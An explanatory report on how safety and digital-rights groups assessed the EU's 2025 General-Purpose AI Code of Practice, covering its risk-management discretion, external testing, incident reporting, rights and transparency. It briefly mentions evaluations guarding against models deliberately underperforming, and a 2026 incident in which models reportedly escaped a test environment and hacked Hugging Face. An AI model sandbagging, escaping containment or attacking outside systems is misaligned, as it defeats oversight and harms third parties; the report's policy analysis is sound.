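# How AI safety and digital-rights groups judged the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025

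## What the Code is and how it was written

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that shows developers of large AI models how to comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the final text on 10 July 2025, after three drafts by 13 independent experts. AI safety organisations, which work on large-scale harm from advanced AI, and digital-rights groups, which work on issues such as privacy, discrimination and free expression, had followed the drafts closely. Their responses ranged from welcoming the final text to accusing American technology companies of stripping it of substance. They disagreed about how much the Code lets companies decide about safety, how it treats fundamental rights, and how lobbying had changed it.

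### The duties in the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems with a particular use, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. The provider is the company or body that develops such a model and places it on the EU market, wherever it is based. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. That is roughly the computation needed to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more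 than a third of the original training computation.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out four duties for every provider. A provider must write technical documentation on the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must give a second set of documents to downstream providers, the companies that build products on the model, so that they understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting rights reservations, the machine-readable notices rightsholders use to opt their works out of text and data mining. It must also publish a summary of the content used for training.

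Providers are exempt from the first two duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights, architecture and usage information public. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The Commission reads the exemption narrowly, so a licence does not qualify if the provider makes money from access to the model. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

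The Act defines systemic risk as a large-scale risk from the most capable models to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model lacks the relevant capabilities, and the Commission then decides. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk.

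The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, which reprints the Act's wording, lists four further duties for providers of these models. They must evaluate the models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the models and the hardware they run on against attack.

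### Why a voluntary code

These duties fill less than a page, and their key terms are vague. The Act does not specify which evaluations reflect the state of the art or what level of cybersecurity is adequate. In EU product law, such detail usually comes from harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. No such standard was available for general-purpose models in 2025, so codes of practice provide this detail until one is.

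The idea of a code seems to go back to November 2023, when the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for large models and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct. Neither the Parliament nor the member states had asked for codes of practice in their own versions of the law. Negotiators added them in the final closed-door talks. The result was a compromise in which the duties are binding and a voluntary text spells them out.

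Under Article 56, a code of practice must cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including the types of systemic risk and the ways to assess and manage them, in proportion to their severity and probability. The AI Office may invite providers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society, industry, academia and independent experts "may support the process". The role that campaigners later complained about therefore stemmed from the wording of the law as well as the habits of the Commission. The article set a deadline of 2 May 2025. If no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself, which would have bound all providers.

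Signing the Code is voluntary. Providers that sign can cite it as their way of complying with the Act, and the European Commission promised them less paperwork and more legal certainty than other providers in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission's invitation to sign said that enforcement for signatories would focus on whether they keep to the Code. For the first year, until August 2026, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

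The Code is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign has the same duties and must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, expected in its *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) that this would mean gap analyses, independent evaluations and extensive documentation, followed by more scrutiny from the regulator. For signatories, the Code's wording largely determines what the AI Office will check, which is why the groups argued over single words in successive drafts.

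### The three chapters

The transparency chapter contains one commitment, to document each model and keep the documentation current. Signatories do this mainly through the Model Documentation Form, a template for facts such as the model's architecture, training data, approved uses and energy consumption. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signatories complete the form before the model reaches the market and keep it for ten years. They give it to the AI Office on request and give downstream providers the parts they need within 14 days. The Code recommends publishing the documentation but does not require it. The chapter keeps the Act's open-source exemption.

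The copyright chapter applies to all signatories, open-source or not. They promise to write and carry out a copyright policy, to collect only lawfully accessible material when crawling the web, and to obey rights reservations such as those in a site's robots.txt file. They also agree to guard against output that infringes copyright and to provide a contact point for complaints. Following the chapter does not guarantee compliance with copyright law, because the courts decide that. The Code does not cover the fourth duty in Article 53, the public summary of training content, because the Act leaves its format to a separate template from the AI Office.

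The safety and security chapter is by far the longest and applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework that sets out how it will assess and reduce systemic risks and which ones it will accept. For each model, it then works through a cycle of identifying the risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards or does not proceed. Every signatory of the chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over the model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The provider reports the outcome to the AI Office in a Model Report before release. Because providers draft their own criteria for acceptable risk, critics and supporters disagree about how much discretion this leaves companies.

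### Ten months of drafting

The AI Office organised the work and appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs across four working groups. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor, led the group on transparency and copyright. The other three groups dealt with systemic risk. The AI researcher Matthias Samwald led the group on risk assessment, the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio led the one on technical safeguards, and the former Dutch member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake led the one on governance. The chairs drafted the text, and more than 1,000 participants sent comments and joined meetings. The participants included model providers, small and medium-sized firms, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society organisations.

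Work on the Code began in the autumn of 2024. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the first draft came out in November 2024, the second in December and the third in March 2025. The final version was due by 2 May, but the chairs did not present the outcome to participants until a closing plenary on 3 July. The Commission published the text a week later. As Andrews pointed out in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that left providers about three weeks before the duties themselves began to apply. Participants had no fourth draft to comment on, so most of them saw any changes made between March and July only once the text was final. The most disputed question is whether industry and the US government used those months to weaken the text.

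The organisations that passed judgement on the Code, or on the way it came about, have different concerns. On the AI safety side:

- SaferAI is a French nonprofit that works on risk management for advanced AI.
- The Future Society is a nonprofit that works on AI governance in Europe and the United States.
- The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and also runs a widely consulted website on the AI Act.

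Others came to the Code from rights, the press or the study of lobbying:

- The Center for Democracy and Technology Europe is the Brussels arm of an American digital-rights group.
- ALLAI approaches AI from its ethical and social side.
- Reporters Without Borders defends press freedom and the public's access to reliable information.
- Corporate Europe Observatory, in Brussels, and LobbyControl, in Germany, investigate corporate lobbying.

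### Approval and signatures

The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, both confirmed after publication that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. At the time, the original *Article 56* allowed the Commission to go further and approve a code by implementing act, a binding measure, and so "give it a general validity within the Union". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July that amended the AI Act, removed this power on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate, but although following the Code in full is strong evidence of compliance, it does not give a signatory immunity.

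On 1 August 2025 the Commission named 26 first signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral AI, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. An earlier version of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page listed 28 full signatories, and the newer version lists 21. Eight small organisations, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, are no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta has joined. None of the large developers has left, and Anthropic, Cohere and Aleph Alpha also remain. The signatories now meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to agree on how to apply the Code.

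Meta is the most prominent company to refuse to sign the Code. When it announced its decision in July 2025, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. A year later, Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, found that Meta's position had not changed. The large Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also absent from the Commission's list of signatories. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The Act provides for the opposite kind of partial signature, in which a provider without a systemic-risk model may limit itself to the Article 53 duties. But the Commission states in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations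 for providers* that most providers of the most advanced models have signed.

### From duties to enforcement

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for models that came onto the market from that day, and older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, when the AI Office gained its powers on schedule. The Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for general-purpose models. The AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

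How hard the AI Office will press providers is less certain. It says it will start with technical talks and use its formal powers only if those fail. Shortly before the August date, SaferAI and other organisations urged the Commission in an open letter to use those powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that only about 35 people at the AI Office worked on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. A Commission official said that 34 of the office's 145 staff worked on regulation and compliance and another 38 on AI safety.

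The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, analyses them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On Mätzler's reading, the AI Office expects a provider either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If that is right, the Code has become the standard even for companies that refused to sign it.

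## Safety and security: how much was left to the companies

A signatory of the safety and security chapter must show that its model's systemic risks are acceptable, but it decides for itself what "acceptable" means. This was The Future Society's main objection. In a statement reported in *What the EU code of practice actually requires*, a Transformer newsletter from the week of publication, it complained that providers had won "unilateral discretion over the most fundamental aspects of risk management", because they identify the systemic risks and set the thresholds themselves. It also objected that Model Reports reach the AI Office only after release, that whistleblower protection is weak, and that providers need no emergency response plan. A group of members of the European Parliament also criticised a late weakening of the provisions on assessing and reducing risk. The chapter's wording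 supports some of these complaints better than others.

### Identifying and analysing the risks

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) requires each signatory to look for systemic risks beyond the four that all signatories must assess. The signatory starts from the types of harm in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk and considers research, past incidents and any relevant information from the AI Office. It then judges which of the risks it has found are systemic. Providers therefore do identify risks themselves, as The Future Society says, but only beyond the four that the Code specifies.

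In *EU Anforderungen KI Anbieter*, the German digital industry association Bitkom criticised what it called a tightened duty of "open-ended risk identification". Susanne Dehmel, a member of its management board, argued in heise online's *AI regulation* that the duty creates legal uncertainty because hardly any established methods exist for many risks to rights and society. Campaigners and companies objected from opposite sides to the same feature of the code, which requires a provider to keep looking for new risks but lets it decide whether the ones it finds count.

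For each identified risk, the signatory gathers background information, tests the model, works out how the harm could occur, and estimates its likelihood and severity. The rules on testing are demanding. Evaluators must use methods that are at least state of the art and include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. They must draw out as much of the model's ability as the relevant malicious users could, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The rules on estimating risk are much looser and allow the signatory to give its estimate as a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical".

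Much of the chapter also depends on the word "appropriate". The glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more advanced. It defines best practice as what providers of these models accept among themselves as best. The companies therefore help set the standard by which the AI Office will judge each of them, except where the Code requires the state of the art.

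### Deciding what is acceptable

The signatory has to define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability, before it can decide whether a risk is acceptable. One tier might begin where a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. At least one tier must be above what the model can already do. The signatory explains how it will use the tiers, justifies its view that they keep risk acceptable, and adds a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail. It may use different criteria for risks other than the four specified ones if tiers do not suit them.

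A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and where necessary withhold, restrict or recall the model.

The Code sets no level of risk that every provider must treat as unacceptable. Two signatories could find the same dangerous capability in their models and reach opposite decisions, and both could comply if they had justified their criteria well enough. The Future Society's objection about thresholds is therefore correct. The American law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, also found that the final text had "stripped back" detail on risk frameworks.

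A signatory must finalise its Safety and Security Framework at least two weeks before its model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. For a first model under the Code, the AI Office should therefore have the provider's criteria about a week before release at the latest. It can question them then, but the Code gives it no right to approve them.

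### Safeguards and security

The Code gives eight examples of safety measures, including filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages. None is compulsory, and the signatory chooses measures that suit the model and withstand attempts to get around them.

The code sets a firmer minimum for protection against theft. Each signatory names the attackers it intends to keep out, and these must include insiders and well-organised criminals. The glossary describes such criminals as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. An appendix lists measures such as encryption, background checks and isolated environments for running models. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

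The Code lets each provider decide whether to expect an attack by a hostile state, which has far greater means than ten professionals. The third draft had also committed signatories to research stronger security. The drafters dropped that commitment, so preparation for better-equipped attackers now depends largely on whether the provider expects them.

### When outsiders must test the model

The rule on external evaluation, or testing by people independent of the provider, changed between drafts. The human-rights group WITNESS, which discusses those changes in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, had objected that the third draft retreated from third-party evaluation as the default. Under the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories were to obtain an outside assessment before release unless the model could be deemed sufficiently safe.

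Under the final Code, qualified independent evaluators must test the model for systemic risk before release, alongside the provider's own staff, with two exceptions.

A provider may skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model it knows well. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the provider must have no reason to foresee a materially different way for it to cause harm. Markus Anderljung, one of the vice-chairs who drafted the chapter, told Transformer that outside evaluators are needed if a model might "pose greater risk than models already on the EU market".

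A new flagship model will rarely qualify, because it normally outperforms its predecessors, but a smaller or cheaper version often could. The choice of reference model is the weak point, because any model on the market before the Code came out can serve as one, even if no outsider ever tested it, provided there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The provider also makes the comparison itself.

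The other exception applies when a provider cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The provider may then go ahead without one, but it must count the missing tests as an extra source of uncertainty and explain in its Model Report why they are missing. This exception could matter a good deal because there are few qualified evaluators.

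After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

### What the AI Office and the public see

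Signatories must write a Model Report before releasing a model. Measure 7.7 requires them to give the report to the AI Office "by the time they place a model on the market". They may delay sending it by up to 15 business days, or three weeks, if the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith and they send an interim report without delay.

The Future Society's claim that the reports arrive only after release is therefore a little too strong. A report can arrive on the day of release, and a provider that uses the delay must still send, by then, its detailed reasons for finding the risks acceptable. It can hold back the full documentation of its tests and safeguards, including external evaluators' reports, for three weeks, so the regulator would have the company's conclusion before all the evidence.

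Even when a company submits its report on time, the AI Office has no time to raise concerns before the model is released. Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank, warned that risky models could enter the EU "without necessary checks and balances". The drafters could not have given the AI Office a veto over releases, because the AI Act has no approval step for general-purpose models and the Code, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes, is meant to explain existing obligations, not add new ones. Setting an earlier deadline for the report would have been a smaller step.

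Jimmy Farrell, who co-leads Pour Demain's work on EU AI policy, also called the rules on public transparency "underwhelming", since companies need to publish only summaries of redacted documents. The Code requires even less than this, because signatories must publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. They need not publish any summary for a similarly safe model. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check whether a provider set sensible thresholds or kept to them.

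### Incidents, emergencies and whistleblowers

Once a model is on the market, the provider monitors it through methods such as user feedback and reports of misuse. It must update the Model Report when something undermines its reasons for finding the risks acceptable, and for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If the model is involved in a serious incident, the provider must report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. Except in exceptional circumstances, the deadline depends on the harm:

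| Harm in which the model was involved | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A provider must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. The reporting deadline runs from when the provider learns of the model's involvement. The provider must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

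The Future Society wanted companies to be required to prepare for serious incidents, not only to report them. The chapter does require some preparation. Signatories must decide who manages the response to serious incidents, put resources into tracking and reporting them, and have a security team ready to deal with breaches. But it does not require a general plan, written in advance, for what the company will do if its model starts to cause large-scale harm. The objection is therefore correct, although some companies have such plans anyway. OpenAI, for example, maintains an AI Safety Incident Response Plan.

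The final Code protects whistleblowers less than the third draft, which had a separate commitment not to retaliate against workers who took information about systemic risks to the authorities. Signatories to the final Code must promote a "healthy risk culture", and non-retaliation is the last of seven examples of what that looks like. The example covers dismissal, demotion, legal action and hostile working conditions, but a company could disregard it and argue that it had promoted a healthy culture in other ways. The Code does not change employees' protection under the EU's whistleblower directive.

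### The case for the chapter

The drafters left so much to providers because they saw finding the best ways to make these models safe as "an evolving challenge", as Samwald and colleagues put it in the chapter's opening principles. They want a provider to be free to use a different method if it can show equal or better results. A fixed list of tests or thresholds might soon have become outdated, and companies could have met it without making their models any safer. The drafters also tried to prevent providers from using this freedom as a loophole: the whole chapter is to be read in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and signatories acknowledge the precautionary principle where the science is incomplete.

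This argument is stronger for methods than for thresholds. People can decide how much help with a weapon is too much without first agreeing on the best way to test for biological risk. Still, if a provider has written down its own limit and promised to stop there, the regulator can hold it to that promise.

Several organisations thought the result worthwhile. WITNESS had objected to the third draft, but it called the final text a significant step and welcomed its treatment of external evaluation and comprehensive risk management as necessary. It urged developers to follow the Code. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* presented the text as a way both to protect users from harm and to demonstrate compliance. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society, had taken part in the drafting, so it was not a fully independent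 judge.

In *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), the London policy institute Chatham House credited the drafters with clarifying the duties in the AI Act and giving other governments a model for making decisions about AI democratically. It expected the Code to have influence beyond Europe despite the controversy. ALLAI found both strengths and weaknesses in the Code, and pointed out that it is meant to change as the technology develops and incidents occur. Gaps in the 2025 text could therefore be closed in later versions.

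### How the discretion worked out in 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code, shows how one large signatory uses its freedom. It sets three concretely described tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, and for loss of control. The top cyber tier, for instance, includes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds what the company considers acceptable.

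OpenAI gives no tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and considers monitoring after release more useful than tests beforehand. It estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks but is still at an early stage with this one. The Code requires an estimate for every identified risk, and tiers for all four specified risks, with no alternative. The unredacted Framework sent to the AI Office may contain more, but on the public evidence, OpenAI has used discretion that the Code does not give it.

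Other passages are also softer than the Code. OpenAI writes that it "may" seek input from external experts, including independent evaluators, whereas the Code generally requires external evaluation. The Code excuses a provider from the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, while OpenAI's version requires only that capabilities have not "materially" changed. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, describes the company's safety work in general terms, mentioning for example its network of outside testers and its cooperation with the American and British AI institutes. It does not explain how OpenAI found the risks of any particular model acceptable.

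Even the rules on who is responsible for risk inside a company needed interpretation. Commitment 8 of the chapter requires a signatory to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, monitoring how it is managed, and checking that the whole process is adequate. The European Commission's study *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, concentrates on the measure that defines these roles, because the need for clarification is greatest there, and supplies a detailed checklist. Such guidance can narrow the companies' discretion without a new Code.

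Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that the AI Office is enforcing definitions that it has little power over and cannot easily compare between companies. She proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind a safety claim, such as when a company decided that it had tested enough. The Code partly does this already, since signatories must explain to the AI Office how they decided to proceed and keep a record of key decisions, but the public has no access to these explanations or records.

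Enforcement has also had to deal with events that the rules do not clearly cover. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a New York Times investigation, which found the case hard to classify under the Act because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The Code's wording is broader, since its incident duties apply "along the entire model lifecycle" and signatories must report cyberattacks within five days. But the AI Office enforces the Act, and the Code cannot extend the Office's legal powers.

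The same investigation found that tight budgets and staffing had hampered enforcement. Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents. It asked how many had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

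The Future Society and Pour Demain, which sharply criticised the Code in 2025, now want the EU to enforce it in full. In an open letter with CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, they argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They called on the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results and the amount of computing power used. They also asked it to follow its requests for information with its own evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

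## Fundamental rights, transparency and copyright

Digital-rights groups' main complaint was that the Code treated harm to people's rights as less important than dangers such as bioweapons or cyberattacks. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes risks to fundamental rights, and its recitals (the explanatory notes at the front of an EU law) give discrimination and loss of privacy as examples. But the third draft made assessing these risks largely optional, and the final Code only partly reversed this.

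### From the first draft to the third

Complaints began with the first draft. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) objected that the list of systemic risks favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms to rights already supported by evidence. In its *Draft GPAI Code of Practice Feedback* (2024), ALLAI asked the drafters to add several risks, including environmental damage and any "broad impact" on a fundamental right. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin found that the early drafts did count infringements of fundamental rights among the systemic risks.

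The third draft of the Code, from March 2025, divided the risks into two lists. Every provider of a model with systemic risk had to assess the "selected" risks. The drafters put discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent in an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration". A provider had to consider these if they were reasonably foreseeable, but was to select one for full assessment only if it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, which the AI Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

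The draft's other safeguards also did not cover risks that stayed in the appendix. Providers had to define an unacceptable level only for selected risks. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks the provider had identified, so they had no duty to point out any it had wrongly omitted.

### The drafters' reasons and the replies

The drafters relied partly on the Act's definition of systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. They read this as excluding harms that weaker models cause just as easily. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argued in response that the Act ties systemic risk to a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A familiar harm such as bias can become much greater when thousands of products depend on one model.

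The AI Act's negotiators objected too. In a letter published on 25 March, they told Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, that they had never intended to make these assessments voluntary. They included Brando Benifei, who had steered the law through the Parliament, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states during Spain's presidency. They thought the drafters had confused the decision about whether a model is powerful or widespread enough to fall under the rules with the decision about which risks its provider must then assess. They argued that once a model qualifies, its provider must assess every kind of risk in the definition.

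The negotiators knew what they had meant, and the recital on discrimination and privacy supports them. But the text they agreed on contains the words "specific to", which describe the risk, not the model, so the other side could rely on the law too. CDT also had an answer that works even on the narrow reading, because some risks to rights grow with capability. It cited research on prejudice against African-American English, which found that larger models can process the dialect better and yet show more prejudice against its speakers.

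The drafters' other main argument was that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT went through those laws one by one:

- Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to AI systems, not to the models inside them. A system built on a systemic-risk model may fall outside the high-risk rules altogether. Where those rules do apply, the system's provider must deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design or technical information, which is little help if the bias comes from the model.
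- The General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data, but regulators were still deciding case by case how it applies to AI models.
- The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to rights only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act applies only to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and it requires no assessment of risks to rights.

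This reply is convincing because the drafters' argument depended on other laws applying to the model's developer, and those laws mostly apply to other parties.

Sixteen organisations and individuals made two further arguments in a joint letter to Virkkunen, *Civil society's urgent warning*. The signatories included the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, the children's-rights group 5Rights, CDT Europe and the European Writers' Council. The safety groups The Future Society and Pour Demain also signed, so some safety groups sided with rights groups in the dispute.

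The drafters had wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories answered that only one of those frameworks seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. They rejected the argument that such harms arise mainly in finished products, saying that the risks depend on how a developer trains and fine-tunes the model. *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional*, by Lazaro Cabrera, Harris and Caroli, also attacked the draft's "faulty logic". Caroli had helped to write the AI Act while on the Parliament's staff.

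### What the final Code restored

The final Code, reproduced in full on an unofficial website by vice-chair Alexander Zacherl (*Code of Practice*, 2025), has no optional appendix. It requires signatories to consider risks to fundamental rights when they list possible risks beyond the four specified ones. They must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, the environment, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

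A listed risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on the model. The Code therefore still applies the capability test that CDT criticized in March, but at a later step, and it exempts the four specified risks.

| | The four specified risks | Other risks to rights |
|---|---|---|
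| Entry into the full assessment | Automatic | Only if the provider judges the risk to be systemic |
| Criteria for acceptable risk | Measurable tiers | Tiers, or other criteria if tiers do not suit the risk |
| Testing and estimation | Required | Required once the provider has identified the risk as systemic |

If a model gives lower scores to job applicants who write in a particular dialect, its provider must consider discrimination. The provider can argue that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, and do nothing further about it, if older and weaker models have the same fault, but that argument fails if the fault gets worse as models grow. The provider makes this judgement itself, but must keep a record of its key decisions for the AI Office.

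The final Code thus restored a duty to consider risks to rights, but not equal status with the four specified risks. One of those four, harmful manipulation, gives rights some automatic protection because it covers manipulation that exploits people's protected characteristics. But it does not cover a model that is biased or invades privacy without manipulating anyone.

The safety chapter's chairs and vice-chairs still preferred a narrow reading on the day of publication. In a statement on Zacherl's site, they urged the Commission to make clear that the obligations apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". If the Commission took that advice, many ordinary forms of discrimination would be excluded at the second step.

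### The verdicts on rights

ALLAI's assessment of the final text, *GPAI Code of Practice*, is more favourable than this wording justifies. ALLAI welcomed that the Code "no longer treats fundamental rights risks as secondary" and no longer distinguishes between "selected" and "other" risks. Those labels have gone, and providers now start with fundamental rights on their list of risks to consider. But the Code still separates risks that a provider must always assess in full from those the provider may rule out.

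ALLAI objected mainly to the idea of an "acceptable" systemic risk. It considers all systemic risks unacceptable and does not want companies to decide otherwise. Taken literally, this position would keep a model off the market whenever its provider found any systemic risk, however small the remaining danger. ALLAI also proposed a more practical rule, that a provider releasing a model despite such a risk should have to show what public benefit the model brings. The Code does not require this.

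CDT and ALLAI disagreed about one safeguard in the earlier drafts, which required providers to define an unacceptable level of risk. CDT valued this requirement because it made providers draw red lines, and wanted it to cover rights. ALLAI thought it set the bar for intervention too high and welcomed its removal. The final Code requires providers to justify the risks they accept, but no longer requires them to mark a tier as unacceptable for any risk.

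WITNESS welcomed the final definition of systemic risk as clearer and more comprehensive, and for including human rights and the integrity of democracy. Bruna Martins dos Santos, its policy and advocacy manager, called the text "more balanced" than the drafts but remained concerned that the drafters had put private companies' interests ahead of stronger protection for rights. Benifei, who had protested in March, told Andrews that the negotiators had secured important provisions on rights and copyright. He added that providers had also won "important concessions" and so had no excuse not to follow the Code.

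CDT's March analysis set a stricter standard, calling for risks to rights to be on the compulsory list without an extra test of whether they came from advanced capabilities. The final text meets neither demand. It also leaves external evaluators to test for the risks the provider has identified, a scope CDT had criticised.

### Who may see the documentation

The transparency chapter's main tool, the Model Documentation Form, first appeared in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, present it as an easy way to gather in one place the information the Act requires. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, the form includes the model's design, training methods and energy consumption. Signatories may use another format if they document the same information.

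The *Model Documentation Form* marks each item for one or more of three audiences:

- **Downstream providers** should receive their items without having to ask. They can also request further information that they need to understand the model or comply with the Act, subject to the protection of trade secrets.
- **The AI Office** must ask. Its request has to give a legal basis and a purpose, and may cover only items that are strictly necessary for its work at that time.
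- **National authorities** must go through the AI Office, for example when they are checking a high-risk system that one company has built on another company's model.

All of them must keep the information confidential.

The Code's transparency chapter requires signatories to publish contact details through which the AI Office and downstream providers can request information, but only encourages them to consider publishing some or all of their model documentation. The AI Act, not the Code, requires them to publish a summary of the training data. WITNESS was therefore mostly wrong to praise the Code for requiring "detailed, publicly accessible documentation" of a model's architecture and design choices, along with summaries of its training data.

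The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, had made the opposite point about the third draft, objecting that providers would have to disclose only "contact details" to the public. That criticism also applies to the final text.

CDT had a related concern about downstream providers. The third draft required model providers to record how they looked for bias, personal data and harmful content in their training data, but did not require them to share those measures with downstream providers. CDT thought this unfair because the draft left downstream providers to deal with the resulting risks to rights. The draft did let them request additional information, as the final Code does, but CDT doubted that model providers would share anything they were not clearly obliged to.

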